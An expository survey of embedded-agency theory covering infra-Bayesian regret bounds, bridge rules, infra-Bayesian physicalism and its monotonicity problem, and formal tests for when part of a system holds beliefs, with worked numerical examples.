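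A set can also describe a predictor, as in Newcomb's problem. The set includes a world for every possible prediction, and each world gives an infinite reward if its prediction is false. The worst case is then always a world with a correct prediction, so the agent takes only the opaque box. The infinite reward looks artificial, and Kosoy says in the interview that one can replace it with an empty set of outcomes, which represents an event the hypothesis forbids. The method fails when both boxes are transparent and the prediction concerns what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because the predictor can leave the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box, and the prediction goes untested.

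### Regret against a guarantee

To say that such an agent learns, we need a standard to compare it with. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use the best reward that a true model guarantees. Let f(a) be the lowest expected reward that the model allows for action a. The regret over T rounds is

T · (highest f(a) of any action) − expected total reward

in the worst environment that fits the model. The agent learns a class of models if its regret under each of them grows more slowly than T, at a rate of at most T^p with p below 1, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. The more usual standard, the best action in hindsight, is too demanding here. For some families of worlds with several steps per episode, regret by that standard has to grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

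Whether an agent can learn a class depends on how much reward it might lose in rounds that teach it little. Appel and Kosoy define a coefficient that measures this loss for a given tolerance ε. They prove that a class is unlearnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can estimate the true model well enough.

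Their estimation method is again a market, with one bettor for each model. With 1,000 models, the total squared distance between the forecasts and the true model stays below about 12.2 with probability 99 per cent, however many rounds there are. That is close to what Bayesian updating achieves with complete hypotheses. The market also needs an extra bettor, who profits when the forecasts are too optimistic about rewards, because a forecast can fit a true model and still overstate the reward. For example, if the model specifies only that an action earns at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is allowed even when the action always earns 0.8.

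The paper applies this to episodes of H steps in a world with S states and A actions, where the environment may choose each transition from a set. Over T episodes, regret is at most about H · √(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). For a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. The paper also improves on a bound from *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) for models that depend linearly on a number of unknown parameters. The new bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square.

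For pure prediction, Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) lets the learner name several possible outcomes. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. For any class of hypotheses, the number of mistakes the best method makes in N rounds is then constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, up to logarithmic factors.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

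In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind and measured how much reward it loses by being cautious. In their simplest test, the agent chooses between two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities in every round. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, even if the first has given more reward so far. A Bayesian with an even prior over the allowed range would do the same, so the agent only has an advantage over Bayesians with a less suitable prior.

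A second test allows some learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better arm sometimes also gives a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky. Regret here is how far the agent's reward falls short of what the best policy would earn if the true world were known.

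| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, about a hundred times that of the Bayesian. The better arm yields 0.4 more per pull in those worlds, so this regret is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

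Defenders of the theory can reply that the worst case is only as bad as the model allows. An agent with low regret under every model in its class will earn about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. In the copy world, "the percept may be anything" and the copying rule are both true, but only the copying rule guarantees any reward, which is 1 per round, so a successful learner ends up earning about 1 per round. This answers the objection when the class contains a true model with a good guarantee. In the first test with two arms, the class contains no such model, and the agent stays cautious forever.

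The agent's behaviour also depends heavily on how the designer represents uncertainty. The agent that gave weights of 0.6 to copying and 0.4 to "anything" had a clear reason to output 1. If the designer had put both possibilities in a single set without weights, the worst case would have been 0 for either output, and the agent would have had no preference. Including one scenario whose worst case is 0 whatever the agent does can therefore leave the agent indifferent between all its policies. If that scenario has its own prior weight instead, it lowers the value of every policy equally and doesn't affect the choice. Infra-Bayesianism reduces the dependence on a precise prior, but the designer still has to decide which uncertainties get probabilities.

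### Mistakes that end the learning

Suppose one of two actions ends all reward forever, and the agent's two hypotheses disagree about which. Whichever action it takes first, it loses all future reward under one of them, so no policy has low regret under both. Ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem, and worst-case reasoning doesn't remove it. The regret bounds avoid it by assuming that each episode starts afresh, so no mistake carries over to the next. That assumption suits a game or a simulation, but an embedded agent can be destroyed in its first episode. Before it has learned anything, it has to rely on whatever its designer built into its hypotheses.

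### The cost of computing with sets

Aryal and colleagues' program represents a convex set, which has infinitely many members, by storing only its corners. This is enough because the lowest expected reward always occurs at a corner and the update creates no new corners. The method works for their small problems, in which the agent chooses an arm or a box and the world has no changing state. They leave large classes of hypotheses and tasks with several steps to future work.

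Appel and Kosoy's algorithm handles episodes with several steps, but it isn't efficient. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can keep regret proportional to √T. A related algorithm does so for two-player games, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves, and there are no such moves to observe when the opponent stands for everything the agent's model leaves out.

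## Connecting a description of the world to the agent's observations

A program for a cellular automaton describes the world from outside, giving the state of every cell at every step. An agent inside the automaton receives only its own percepts, so it can't test the program until it knows which cells produce them. Researchers at MIRI named this problem naturalized induction.

Soares (2015) argues in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that Solomonoff's environments, scoring rule and prior are hard to adapt to an embedded agent. The environments should be programs that contain the agent, but nobody has a good definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. An agent could also improve its score by building better sensors or by making its surroundings more predictable, and it is unclear whether either should count as good prediction. If some possible realities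 can't be generated by any program, program length can't measure their simplicity.

Restricting the agent to small hypotheses makes the problem worse. Suppose it considers 1,000 programs that each run for up to a million steps between percepts. Running them all may take a billion steps, so the world that contains the agent may need at least that many, which is more than any of its programs can run. Soares points out that such an agent assigns zero probability to its own existence.

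In Soares's Heating Up game, the agent's hardware can affect its reward. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, or it can crack a code and take all ten. Cracking the code takes a lot of computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Two agents that take the same action can therefore earn different rewards, 10 with a cool processor and 0 with a hot one. No environment in Hutter's framework allows this, because percepts in that framework depend only on the agent's actions. When Soares announced the paper online (So8res, 2015, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*), a reader asked why the agent's sensors couldn't report its temperature. They could, and the agent might learn from the readings. But the readings would depend on the agent's internal calculations, so the environment that produced them would still be outside Hutter's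 framework.

### Bridge rules

The obvious solution is to add a bridge rule to each description of the world. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Rob Bensinger illustrates this with an agent called Cai, which sees four patches of colour at a time, each cyan, magenta or yellow. Cai believes it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid of white, grey and black tiles, and that the patches show the tiles below, left, above and right of it.

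After sixteen patches, two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. In one, each shade always produces the same colour, but the tiles change according to several rules with exceptions. In the other, the tiles change by a single law, under which neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but the bridge rule has an exception. A grey tile above Cai looks the same as a black one. The two hypotheses predict different colours from here on.

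The prior therefore has to penalize complexity in both parts of a hypothesis, the description of the world and the bridge rule. If the prior ignored the complexity of bridge rules, an agent could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a very long rule connecting the apricot's atoms to everything the agent has ever experienced. If the prior allowed only the simplest bridge rules, the agent would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its experiences.

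### What a bridge rule costs

Suppose a 100-bit program generates a world with 2^20 (about a million) places that could be the source of the agent's percepts. Specifying one of them takes 20 bits, so the complete hypothesis takes 120 bits. The alternatives are programs that output the percepts directly, without generating a world.

If the percepts have no simple pattern, the main alternative to the world program is a program that tosses a coin for each percept. If the coin-tossing program takes 30 bits, it starts with odds of 2^90 to 1 in its favour, and each percept that the world program predicts correctly halves those odds. The two programs are equally probable after 90 correct predictions, and after 100 the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the world program. But the percepts at the agent's location might alternate between 0 and 1. A 12-bit program for this pattern then has odds of 2^108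 to 1 over the world program, and it keeps them until the pattern breaks, when the world program becomes the more probable of the two if it predicted the break.

The 20 bits are the information the agent needs to find its place. If every place in the world showed the same alternating pattern, the weights of all million versions of the hypothesis would add up to 2^(−100), as if specifying the location took no bits. If half of the remaining places fit each new percept, about 20 percepts are enough to single out one place.

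A realistic bridge rule would be far longer. It would have to translate quantum fields into the pixels of a camera, for example, and Kosoy suspects that this takes more bits than the laws of physics themselves. The extra length does limited harm to pure prediction, because the rule adds at most its own length to the agent's total surprise. An agent that has to act can lose much more. Suppose it earns a reward only by entering the right 20-bit password, and a wrong guess reveals only that the guess was wrong. Although the password takes only 20 bits to describe, the agent needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find it.

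### When someone alters the hardware

Suppose an engineer moves the agent's sensor to another place in round 1,000. A bridge rule that names a fixed place now predicts the wrong percepts. The agent can repair the rule by adding the round number, which takes about 10 bits, and the new place, which takes 20. The repaired rule is 50 bits long instead of 20, so the agent recovers after about 30 bits of surprise.

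Before the sensor moves in round 1,000, the agent wrongly expects the move to make no difference to what it sees. A better rule would take the percepts from wherever the sensor is, but that rule has to describe the sensor in the language of the world program. Suppose it takes 50 bits, 30 more than the rule that takes percepts from a fixed place. Both rules predict the same percepts until round 1,000, so no earlier observation can help the agent choose between them. The agent therefore favours the fixed place by 2^30, or about a billion, to 1.

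Experience can correct this. After one move, the repaired rule and the better rule are equally long, and after a second move the better rule is favoured by a billion to 1. But an agent can't learn this way about a change that destroys it. If a rock smashes the sensor, the rule with a fixed place still predicts a steady supply of percepts. *Naturalized Induction* lists this as the anvil problem, one of the questions any solution has to answer. A complete bridge rule would specify when there are no percepts, and the agent would have to get that part right without ever testing it.

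A designer could instead fix the bridge rule permanently. Bensinger objects that designers don't know for certain how an agent's percepts arise from physics, and that a fixed rule is especially dangerous if the hardware will change.

### Hypotheses that favour the observer

Bridge rules also distort which events look simple. In an interview with Daniel Filan on episode 14 of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy imagines that someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. A dualistic agent can easily describe the moment when every pixel goes black, so it might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until then and a constant of nature changes afterwards. If describing this exception takes 15 extra bits, the hypothesis gets 1/32,768 of the weight of ordinary physics. A physicist would give it far less, because a physical description of this particular camera and towel would be very long.

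Someone could exploit the same bias. Suppose intelligent beings in a simpler universe simulate the agent's percepts and write them into something easy to locate, such as the spins of certain electrons. If this makes the bridge rule 100 bits shorter, the agent favours the simulation by 2^100 to 1. The simulators can then predict that a disaster will happen unless the agent does what they want. The prediction may be false, but an agent that obeys never finds out. Kosoy finds this scenario more convincing the longer she thinks about it, although it sounds absurd and requires the simulators to know a good deal about the agent.

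Bensinger asks in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* whether an agent could avoid such rules. An agent that updates its hypotheses on its percepts needs some connection between the two. The only alternative Bensinger knows of is updateless decision theory, in which the agent chooses a policy for all possible histories in advance and never revises its hypotheses.

### Hypotheses about computations and physics

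In 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, an updateless theory. Its hypotheses describe the world from outside and have no bridge rules. Instead, the agent knows its own program and works out where in the world that program is running.

Each hypothesis concerns two sets. The first, Γ, contains every possible assignment of outputs to a finite list of programs. With three programs that each output a bit, Γ has eight members, and only one of them is correct. The second, Φ, contains the possible states or histories of the physical world. Φ can differ between hypotheses, because one may describe the world in terms of tiles and another in terms of atoms.

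A hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x), where y belongs to Γ and x to Φ. As in other infra-Bayesian theories, the agent judges a policy by the worst distribution in the set. The hypothesis usually leaves the outputs y open but specifies how the physical state x depends on them. For example, an agent may have no idea what a long calculation will yield but still be sure that the computer's screen will show the answer.

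To find out which programs the world runs, Kosoy and Appel use the bridge transform. It adds a third variable, α, which is the set of outputs that the physical world leaves open. If there is one program with an output of 0 or 1, then α = {0} means that the world has settled the output as 0, so it must be running the program. If α = {0, 1}, nothing in the world depends on the output. A distribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transformed hypothesis if it passes two tests:

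1. The output y is always in α.
2. Take any rule s that turns outputs into outputs. Replace y with s(y), drop the cases where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The remaining probabilities must not exceed those of some distribution in the original hypothesis.

The second test gives α its meaning. If the world leaves an output open, changing that output while keeping the physical state the same should give something the hypothesis still allows.

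### The smallest case

The copy world is an example with one program and one physical fact. The program is the agent's own code, which outputs its first action y, and the physical state x is the first percept. The copying hypothesis contains every distribution in which x = y.

Suppose a distribution gives probability 1 to y = 0, α = {0, 1} and x = 0. Changing the output to 1 gives y = 1 and x = 0, which violates the copying rule, so the distribution fails. With α = {0}, it passes, because the changed output is not in α and the case is not counted. The transform therefore implies that the copy world runs the agent's program.

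Suppose the percept is a fair coin toss and the physical state includes nothing else. Changing the program's output never contradicts this hypothesis, so α = {0, 1} passes. But α = {0} and α = {1} also pass, so the program may or may not be running.

Noise gives an intermediate result. For one program with two possible outputs, the highest probability that it is not running is the overlap between the two distributions of the physical state:

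sum over x of the smaller of P(x | y = 0) and P(x | y = 1)

| World | P(x = 1) if y = 0 | P(x = 1) if y = 1 | Overlap | Is the program running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the output | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Copies it, with one bit in ten wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | With probability at least 0.8 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Possibly |

The middle row makes sense because such a world is equivalent to one that copies the output 80 per cent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise.

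When the agent has several hypotheses, it transforms each one separately, discards the physical states and then averages the results. Averaging before the transform could erase the record of the agent's output. For example, one hypothesis might describe a world that copies the output into the percept, and another a world that inverts it. Each world records the output perfectly, but in an equal mixture of the two, the percept would be a coin toss whatever the output. Transforming first also lets the agent average hypotheses that describe physics in different terms, because the transformed hypotheses all concern the same programs.

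### Why ordinary probabilities are not enough

In the coin world, suppose a Bayesian agent gives each output of the program a probability of exactly 1/2, and suppose the world leaves the output open. If we change every output to 1, the probability of output 1 becomes 1, but the hypothesis fixes it at 1/2, so the distribution fails the second test. The same calculation rules out any positive probability for α = {0, 1}, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The transform therefore implies that the coin is running the program, even though the two are unconnected.

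The same thing happens if the agent is certain of an output. An agent that knows that 2 + 2 = 4 will conclude that every world computes this sum. The transform detects a connection by varying the output and checking whether the physical state must vary with it. A single probability distribution does not let the transform vary the output, so every program appears to be running. The theory therefore needs sets of distributions.

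### How the agent finds itself

An agent's program takes a history as input and returns an action. Kosoy explains to Filan how the agent can tell whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes that its program, given a red room as input, returns "raise the left hand", and then supposes that it returns "raise the right hand" instead. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the world runs the program with that input, so the hypothesis predicts the red room.

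The 100-bit world from before no longer needs 20 bits for a location. A law that changes when the camera goes black would have to describe the camera in physical terms, so it gets almost no weight. A hypothesis may also describe a world that doesn't run the agent, which lets the agent consider its own destruction or ask which theories explain why it exists.

The reduction in description length depends on the agent knowing its own program. A dualistic agent could adopt the same prior only by including that program in its hypotheses, which would lengthen them by the length of the program. AIXI can't do this, because no finite program computes it. In effect, the designer supplies the information that a bridge rule would otherwise contain.

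An agent of this kind has no separate step for updating. If a hypothesis describes a world that never runs the agent's program on a history h, every choice after h has the same expected loss under that hypothesis. The agent's decision after h therefore depends only on the hypotheses whose worlds do run its program on h, as it would after a Bayesian update.

To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only the cases in which its program's outputs agree with the policy. It applies this restriction only to histories it has lived through, meaning the world also ran the program at every earlier stage. Otherwise, the agent would be responsible for the actions of a copy that someone had started with false memories, and it couldn't trust its memory enough to learn anything.

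The agent's loss depends only on which programs run and what they output. A selfish agent wants the world to run its own program with pleasant inputs. An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which paperclips can be defined, and it wants the world to run that model with many paperclips in it. Simulated paperclips count as much as any others. The number of copies of a program doesn't matter. Kosoy argues that this number has no clear meaning, since two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors is harder to classify.

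Kosoy and Appel checked the theory against the dualistic model. If the environment responds only to the agent's past actions and a selfish agent can't simulate itself, each policy has the same expected loss in both. The results can differ if the environment simulates the agent in situations that never occur, because a physicalist agent counts those simulations as experiences.

### The monotonicity problem

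In the coin world, the transform could not rule out that the program was running. This is true in general, because a more detailed description might always reveal a dependence that a coarser one missed. If the physical state in the coin world included the tape on which the agent writes its action, for instance, the program would turn out to be running. An agent that believes in quantum fields can't rule out some finer structure beneath them that runs other programs.

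This can prevent an agent's values from affecting its choices. Suppose an agent has a loss of 0.9 if the world runs a program that simulates a person in pain, and 0.3 if it doesn't. The agent can switch on a machine that runs the program or leave it off. Switching it on gives a loss of 0.9. Leaving it off has the same worst-case loss, because the program may still be running somewhere else. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two, even though it prefers that the program not run.

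Such an agent's behaviour can depend only on losses that never rise when more programs run, a restriction Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Suppose a selfish agent can see only a red room or a green room. Seeing neither must be at least as bad as seeing one of them, and seeing one must be at least as bad as having copies that see both. Death is therefore the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and the destruction of everything is the worst outcome for any agent. Creating another world, however miserable, can never make things worse. Most people can imagine a life or a world that is worse than nothing, so this theory can't represent their values directly.

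A designer can partly avoid the problem by assigning losses to larger computations. If the loss depends on a program that simulates a whole society, the agent can prefer a happy society to a miserable one, because the program runs either way. But an empty world must still be at least as bad as the miserable society. Kosoy and Appel guessed that this would rarely matter in practice, since something must already have gone badly wrong if those are the only options. They also suggested that people may not be physicalists in the theory's sense, or that the formalism may contain a mistake.

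### Programs that are not running

An April 2025 version of the theory removes the requirement. Its conservative bridge transform starts with the distributions that pass the original tests and selects those that leave as many outputs open as possible. It then adds whatever the result needs to be a consistent hypothesis. In effect, it counts a program as running only if the hypothesis implies that it must be.

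In the coin world, only α = {0, 1} remains, so the program is not running. The agent with the machine now expects a loss of 0.3 with the machine off and 0.9 with it on, so it leaves the machine off. In the copy world, the program is running under both transforms.

Under the old transform, narrowing a hypothesis never added new possibilities, but under the new, conservative transform it can. Suppose the physical world has only one possible state and the agent knows nothing about a program's output. The conservative transform then implies that the program isn't running. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the program is running, although nothing physical has changed. For the agent with the machine, this would raise the loss from 0.3 to 0.9. The agent could still reason roughly about the program in pain, but it would have an incentive not to find out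 exactly what the program outputs.

One defence of this is that an agent is part of the world, so anything it has worked out is recorded in its memory. That seems right for facts the agent has learned, but it doesn't cover facts the designer wrote into a hypothesis from the start, which the transform also treats as physically settled.

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still says something true about learning. An agent can gather evidence that a program is running, but it can't become similarly confident that the program isn't running anywhere, since there may always be more of the world to examine. The new version lets an agent care whether a program is running without giving it a reliable way to tell.

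### When does physics reflect a computation?

A more basic doubt is whether the theory explains what it means for a physical process to carry out a computation. One critic accepts that the theory gives consistent answers and calls it a plausible guess, but can't use it to resolve ordinary puzzles, such as whether someone who drinks alcohol starts running a different algorithm. The critic also objects to the idea that the universe has a list of every program's outputs in addition to its physical state. Kosoy replies that we should judge a philosophical theory by its mathematical elegance, whether it meets reasonable requirements, and how well it fits other trusted theories. She thinks explaining our intuitions would be useful but would depend on messy details of human psychology.

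The small examples support part of the criticism. The copying hypothesis already specified how the percept depends on the program's output. The transform only worked out the consequences, and it doesn't determine which hypothesis is correct for a given brain or laptop. Kosoy answers that the agent should start with a simplicity prior over all such connections and let the evidence favour some of them. She has outlined how to build such a prior, but much depends on it, and the 2021 theory didn't include one.

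It also proved no bounds on the agent's regret. Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents. It doesn't require the agent to learn about the physical world, because a single mistake in that world can end all further learning. The agent's prior over physical worlds, given the outputs of programs, stays fixed, and the agent has to learn those outputs.

The agent has three parts. During training, a learner runs experiments on a simulator, which is a general-purpose computer. When the training time τ is up, the learner writes a program for a controller, which then deals with the outside world. For each τ, the regret is the agent's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss it could have achieved by acting differently at that point. The definition requires that

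average regret over all τ below N ≤ ε · (average probability that the agent exists)

where ε shrinks to zero as N grows. The factor on the right means that the agent must do well even in worlds where it is unlikely to exist. It must also be able to randomise, because a hostile world could otherwise alter the results of exactly those experiments that the agent was going to run.

So far this is a standard to aim for, and the 2025 version still lists the lack of a learning theory as its largest gap. The definition also assumes that the simulator reports its results correctly, and it ignores side effects of the experiments. An agent could satisfy the definition and still lose the Heating Up game by cracking the code during training and overheating before the controller made its first move.

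## Testing whether part of a formal world holds beliefs

A physicalist agent starts from its own program and works out which worlds run it. A designer looking at a symbolic environment from outside instead has to work out whether some part of it, such as a block of cells, is a Bayesian agent. The designer knows every rule and can inspect every cell, but has no program to search for, so the bridge transform doesn't help.

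### Matching physical changes to Bayesian updates

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, give a test for the belief half of this question. The part has a set of states and a rule for changing state on each input. The designer proposes a model φ(s | h), which is the probability of input s under hypothesis h, and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each state y a probability distribution ψ(h | y) over the hypotheses. The reading is consistent if

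ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) · φ(s | h) / f(s | y)

whenever input s can take the part from state y to state y′. Here f(s | y) is the forecast for s, the average of φ(s | h) weighted by ψ(h | y). In other words, the designer can read off the belief and apply Bayes' rule, or let the part change and then read off the belief, and the result must be the same.

For example, a counter records coin flips in two numbers, i and j. It starts at (1, 1) and adds 1 to i for each head and 1 to j for each tail. Let h be the coin's probability of heads. State (i, j) can be read as a belief about h with a density proportional to h^(i−1) · (1 − h)^(j−1). The starting density is flat, so the prior is uniform. Bayes' rule multiplies the density by h after a head and by 1 − h after a tail, which gives exactly the belief that the new state represents.

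| Toss | State | Density proportional to | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 | 1/2 |
| Heads | (2, 1) | h | 2/3 |
| Heads | (3, 1) | h² | 3/4 |
| Tails | (3, 2) | h² · (1 − h) | 3/5 |
| Heads | (4, 2) | h³ · (1 − h) | 2/3 |

The coin example would fail the test with the paper's formula as printed, which swaps h and 1 − h. Under that model, the belief after one head should be proportional to 1 − h, but state (2, 1) still stands for a density proportional to h.

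A system can pass the test with beliefs that are consistent but wrong about the process that produces its inputs. If heads and tails alternate forever, the counter still passes, but its forecasts stay near 1/2 because none of its hypotheses can express the pattern.

### One counter, many beliefs

The same counter passes the test under other readings. Suppose the only hypotheses are the biases 3/4 and 1/4, the pair that made an earlier agent switch forever between false beliefs. The odds then depend only on the difference between the counts. At (4, 2) they are 9 to 1 (3² to 1) in favour of 3/4, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 · 0.75 + 0.1 · 0.25 = 0.70 instead of 0.67.

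The designer can use any prior over the bias. If the designer multiplies every density in the table by that prior and rescales, the updates still match. For example, a prior proportional to h⁹ · (1 − h)⁹, which is concentrated around 1/2, gives a forecast of 13/24, or about 0.54, at (4, 2). The counter's rules therefore determine how its beliefs change, but the beliefs themselves also depend on which prior the designer chooses.

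### Parts that pass without learning

A cell that stays 0 forever passes the test if we read it as certain that the coin is fair, because Bayes' rule never changes a probability of 1 and the cell's belief never changes either. The cell also passes if we read it as certain that the coin always lands heads, even when tails comes up. Bayes' rule gives no posterior after an input that was given probability zero, so the test allows any belief after tails.

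The test accepts a constant cell but excludes some real learners. Under a uniform prior, each new combination of head and tail counts requires a different belief, so a part with finitely many states can't keep passing. Twenty cells that are each 0 or 1 have about a million states, enough to give every combination its own state for up to 1,446 tosses. Noise is a bigger problem, even when it is rare. If every state has some chance of following every other on every input, the equation forces all states to stand for the same belief, so a counter that jumps to a random state once in a billion tosses would fail. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar test exists for approximate updating, but they don't supply one.

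Requiring different beliefs in different states would exclude the constant cell, but not a clock. A part that flips between 0 and 1 every round, whatever its input, can be read as tracking an outside signal that alternates in step with it. Similar cases arise in control theory, where the internal model principle holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that can cancel a class of disturbances contains a model of their source. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that such models have a consistent reading as beliefs, though over sets of possibilities instead of probabilities. The beliefs follow the changing source, but the inputs never affect them.

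Suppose we also require that, from some state, two different inputs lead to different beliefs. That excludes the constant cell and the clock, but not a cell that stores the latest percept, because we can interpret that cell as being certain of what the percept was. Such a cell may hold a belief in a thin sense, but it isn't a Bayesian agent, because a Bayesian agent uses its beliefs to choose actions.

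### Beliefs that guide actions

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to parts that act. The designer chooses a good set, which contains the combined states of the part and its environment that count as success, and then looks inside it for a regulating set, a non-empty set of combined states that the system never leaves once it is there. When the part is in state x, its belief is the set of environment states that occur together with x in the regulating set. The paper proves that these beliefs update consistently, meaning that a new belief never rules out an environment state that the last belief, action and input leave open. So any part that can keep the system in the good set can be read as having a model of its environment.

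The beliefs attributed to a thermostat can depend heavily on which regulating set the designer chooses. Suppose a room gains one degree per step with the heater on and loses one with it off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater off if the temperature is at least 22 °C, and on otherwise. The good set is 19 to 25 °C. One regulating set has two members, "on at 21" and "off at 22", which follow each other forever. Under this reading, the thermostat always knows the exact temperature, because the heater's state determines it. The largest regulating set allows 19 to 24 °C with the heater on and 20 to 25 °C with it off. Under that reading, the thermostat is far less certain, although neither it nor the room has changed.

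The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has one state and no sensors. It attributes to the doorstop one unchanging belief, that the world is somewhere in the regulating set. Virgo and colleagues call this reading trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose knowledge changes with every clue. They think the difference is that the detective is "intertwined" with the environment, but they do not define the term.

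A reasonable minimum condition would be that, from some state the part can reach, different inputs lead to different beliefs, which lead to different actions. The thermostat meets this condition, while the doorstop, the clock and the memory cell don't. An agent certain of everything from the start would also fail, which seems acceptable because nothing in its workings would distinguish it from a constant.

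Observation alone is not enough to check the condition. In the copy world, a part that can only output 1 behaves exactly like the agent with three rules (copy, invert, coin), because both output 1 and then see 1. But a designer who knows the rules can copy each part into a separate simulation and feed it a percept of 0. The agent then gives inverting a probability of 2/3 and outputs 0 next, while the other part outputs 1 again.

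### Bits on the world's tape

These tests assume that someone has already marked out the part. One way to avoid this is to define the agent by how it starts. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, do so in two stages. In the first, the environment can rewrite the agent's code and memory, but an outside device still runs the code. In the second, the environment runs the code as well. We can picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which initially holds the agent's program. If πₜ is the content of that tape at step t, then

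V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over all possible contents πₜ. The function ρ is the designer's forecast of what the environment will do, u is the value the designer puts on the outcome, and γₜ is the weight given to step t. The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits with the highest value V. Separate actions and percepts no longer appear in the formula.

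Orseau and Ring give the example of an agent in a cellular automaton. A pattern of cells serves as the agent's "heart", and u is 1 as long as the heart survives. If moving patterns can destroy the heart, the best initial program may need to detect and avoid them. But in Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on its eight neighbours, a square of four live cells on an otherwise empty grid lasts forever. If that square is the heart and nothing threatens it, the square is already an optimal agent, even though it has no beliefs.

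This partly supports Wyeth and Hutter's complaint that the model assumes too little. The model's defenders can answer that a definition of good design should judge programs by their results, and that whether beliefs help depends on the world. That is fair when choosing a program to build, but it doesn't help a designer who has found a pattern and wants to know what it is. Orseau and Ring also note that the boundary between agent and environment may blur soon after the first step, and they leave open who the agent is.

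### A machine inside a machine

A designer who has a particular agent in mind can instead look for it in the world's rules. Both the agent and the world are Turing machines, drawn as diagrams of states. Each arrow between states shows which symbol the machine reads, which it writes and how its head moves. The agent might be a small machine that copies a bit into the next cell, goes back and stops. The world contains this agent if we can pair each of the agent's states with a state of the world so that every arrow in the agent's diagram has an identical arrow between the paired states in the world's diagram. A computer can check this quickly.

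Under this definition, the world has to run the agent from start to finish without a break. A looser version lets the world take other steps between the agent's steps. For example, the head might move away to update a falling rock, then return to the agent, or never return if the rock has hit the agent. This version allows for an agent that shares its world with other processes and can stop halfway through a calculation. But it only requires a path between the paired states, and the steps along that path might erase what the agent has just written.

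Both versions can also miss an agent that exists only as symbols on the tape, because they search the world's table of rules, and a universal machine has the same table whatever program it runs. Their results also depend on how the designer wrote the agent. Accepting any machine that computes the same function as the agent would fix this, but no program can decide in general whether two machines compute the same function.

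### A finite agent in an unbounded world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a finite group of cells, some of which serve as its inputs and outputs. The group is part of a world that can run any algorithm and in which every cell follows the same rule, which depends only on a limited neighbourhood. In the Game of Life, which is one such world, predicting a 10-by-10 block one step ahead requires the block and the 44 cells around it, and predicting it two steps ahead requires the block and the 96 cells around it. The paper proves that if the agent's input cells are exactly the surrounding cells needed for some number of steps, the group is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in an environment that it only partly observes. This is the usual model of an agent and its environment,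 although the world's rules do not separate the two.

The paper then proves that capacity always limits such an agent. Twenty cells with two values each have 2^20 states, so under constant input their behaviour must start to repeat within about a million steps. They can't mark the prime-numbered rounds forever, although the surrounding world can. Adding cells delays the repetition but never prevents it. This supports the big world hypothesis, that the world is always bigger than the agent, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution.

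To measure adaptation, Lewandowski and colleagues define interactivity as

K(future) − K(future | past)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the agent's inputs and outputs over some future period, either from nothing or with the past as input. They prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach is roughly proportional to its capacity, and that an agent seeking to maximise it does worse if it stops learning.

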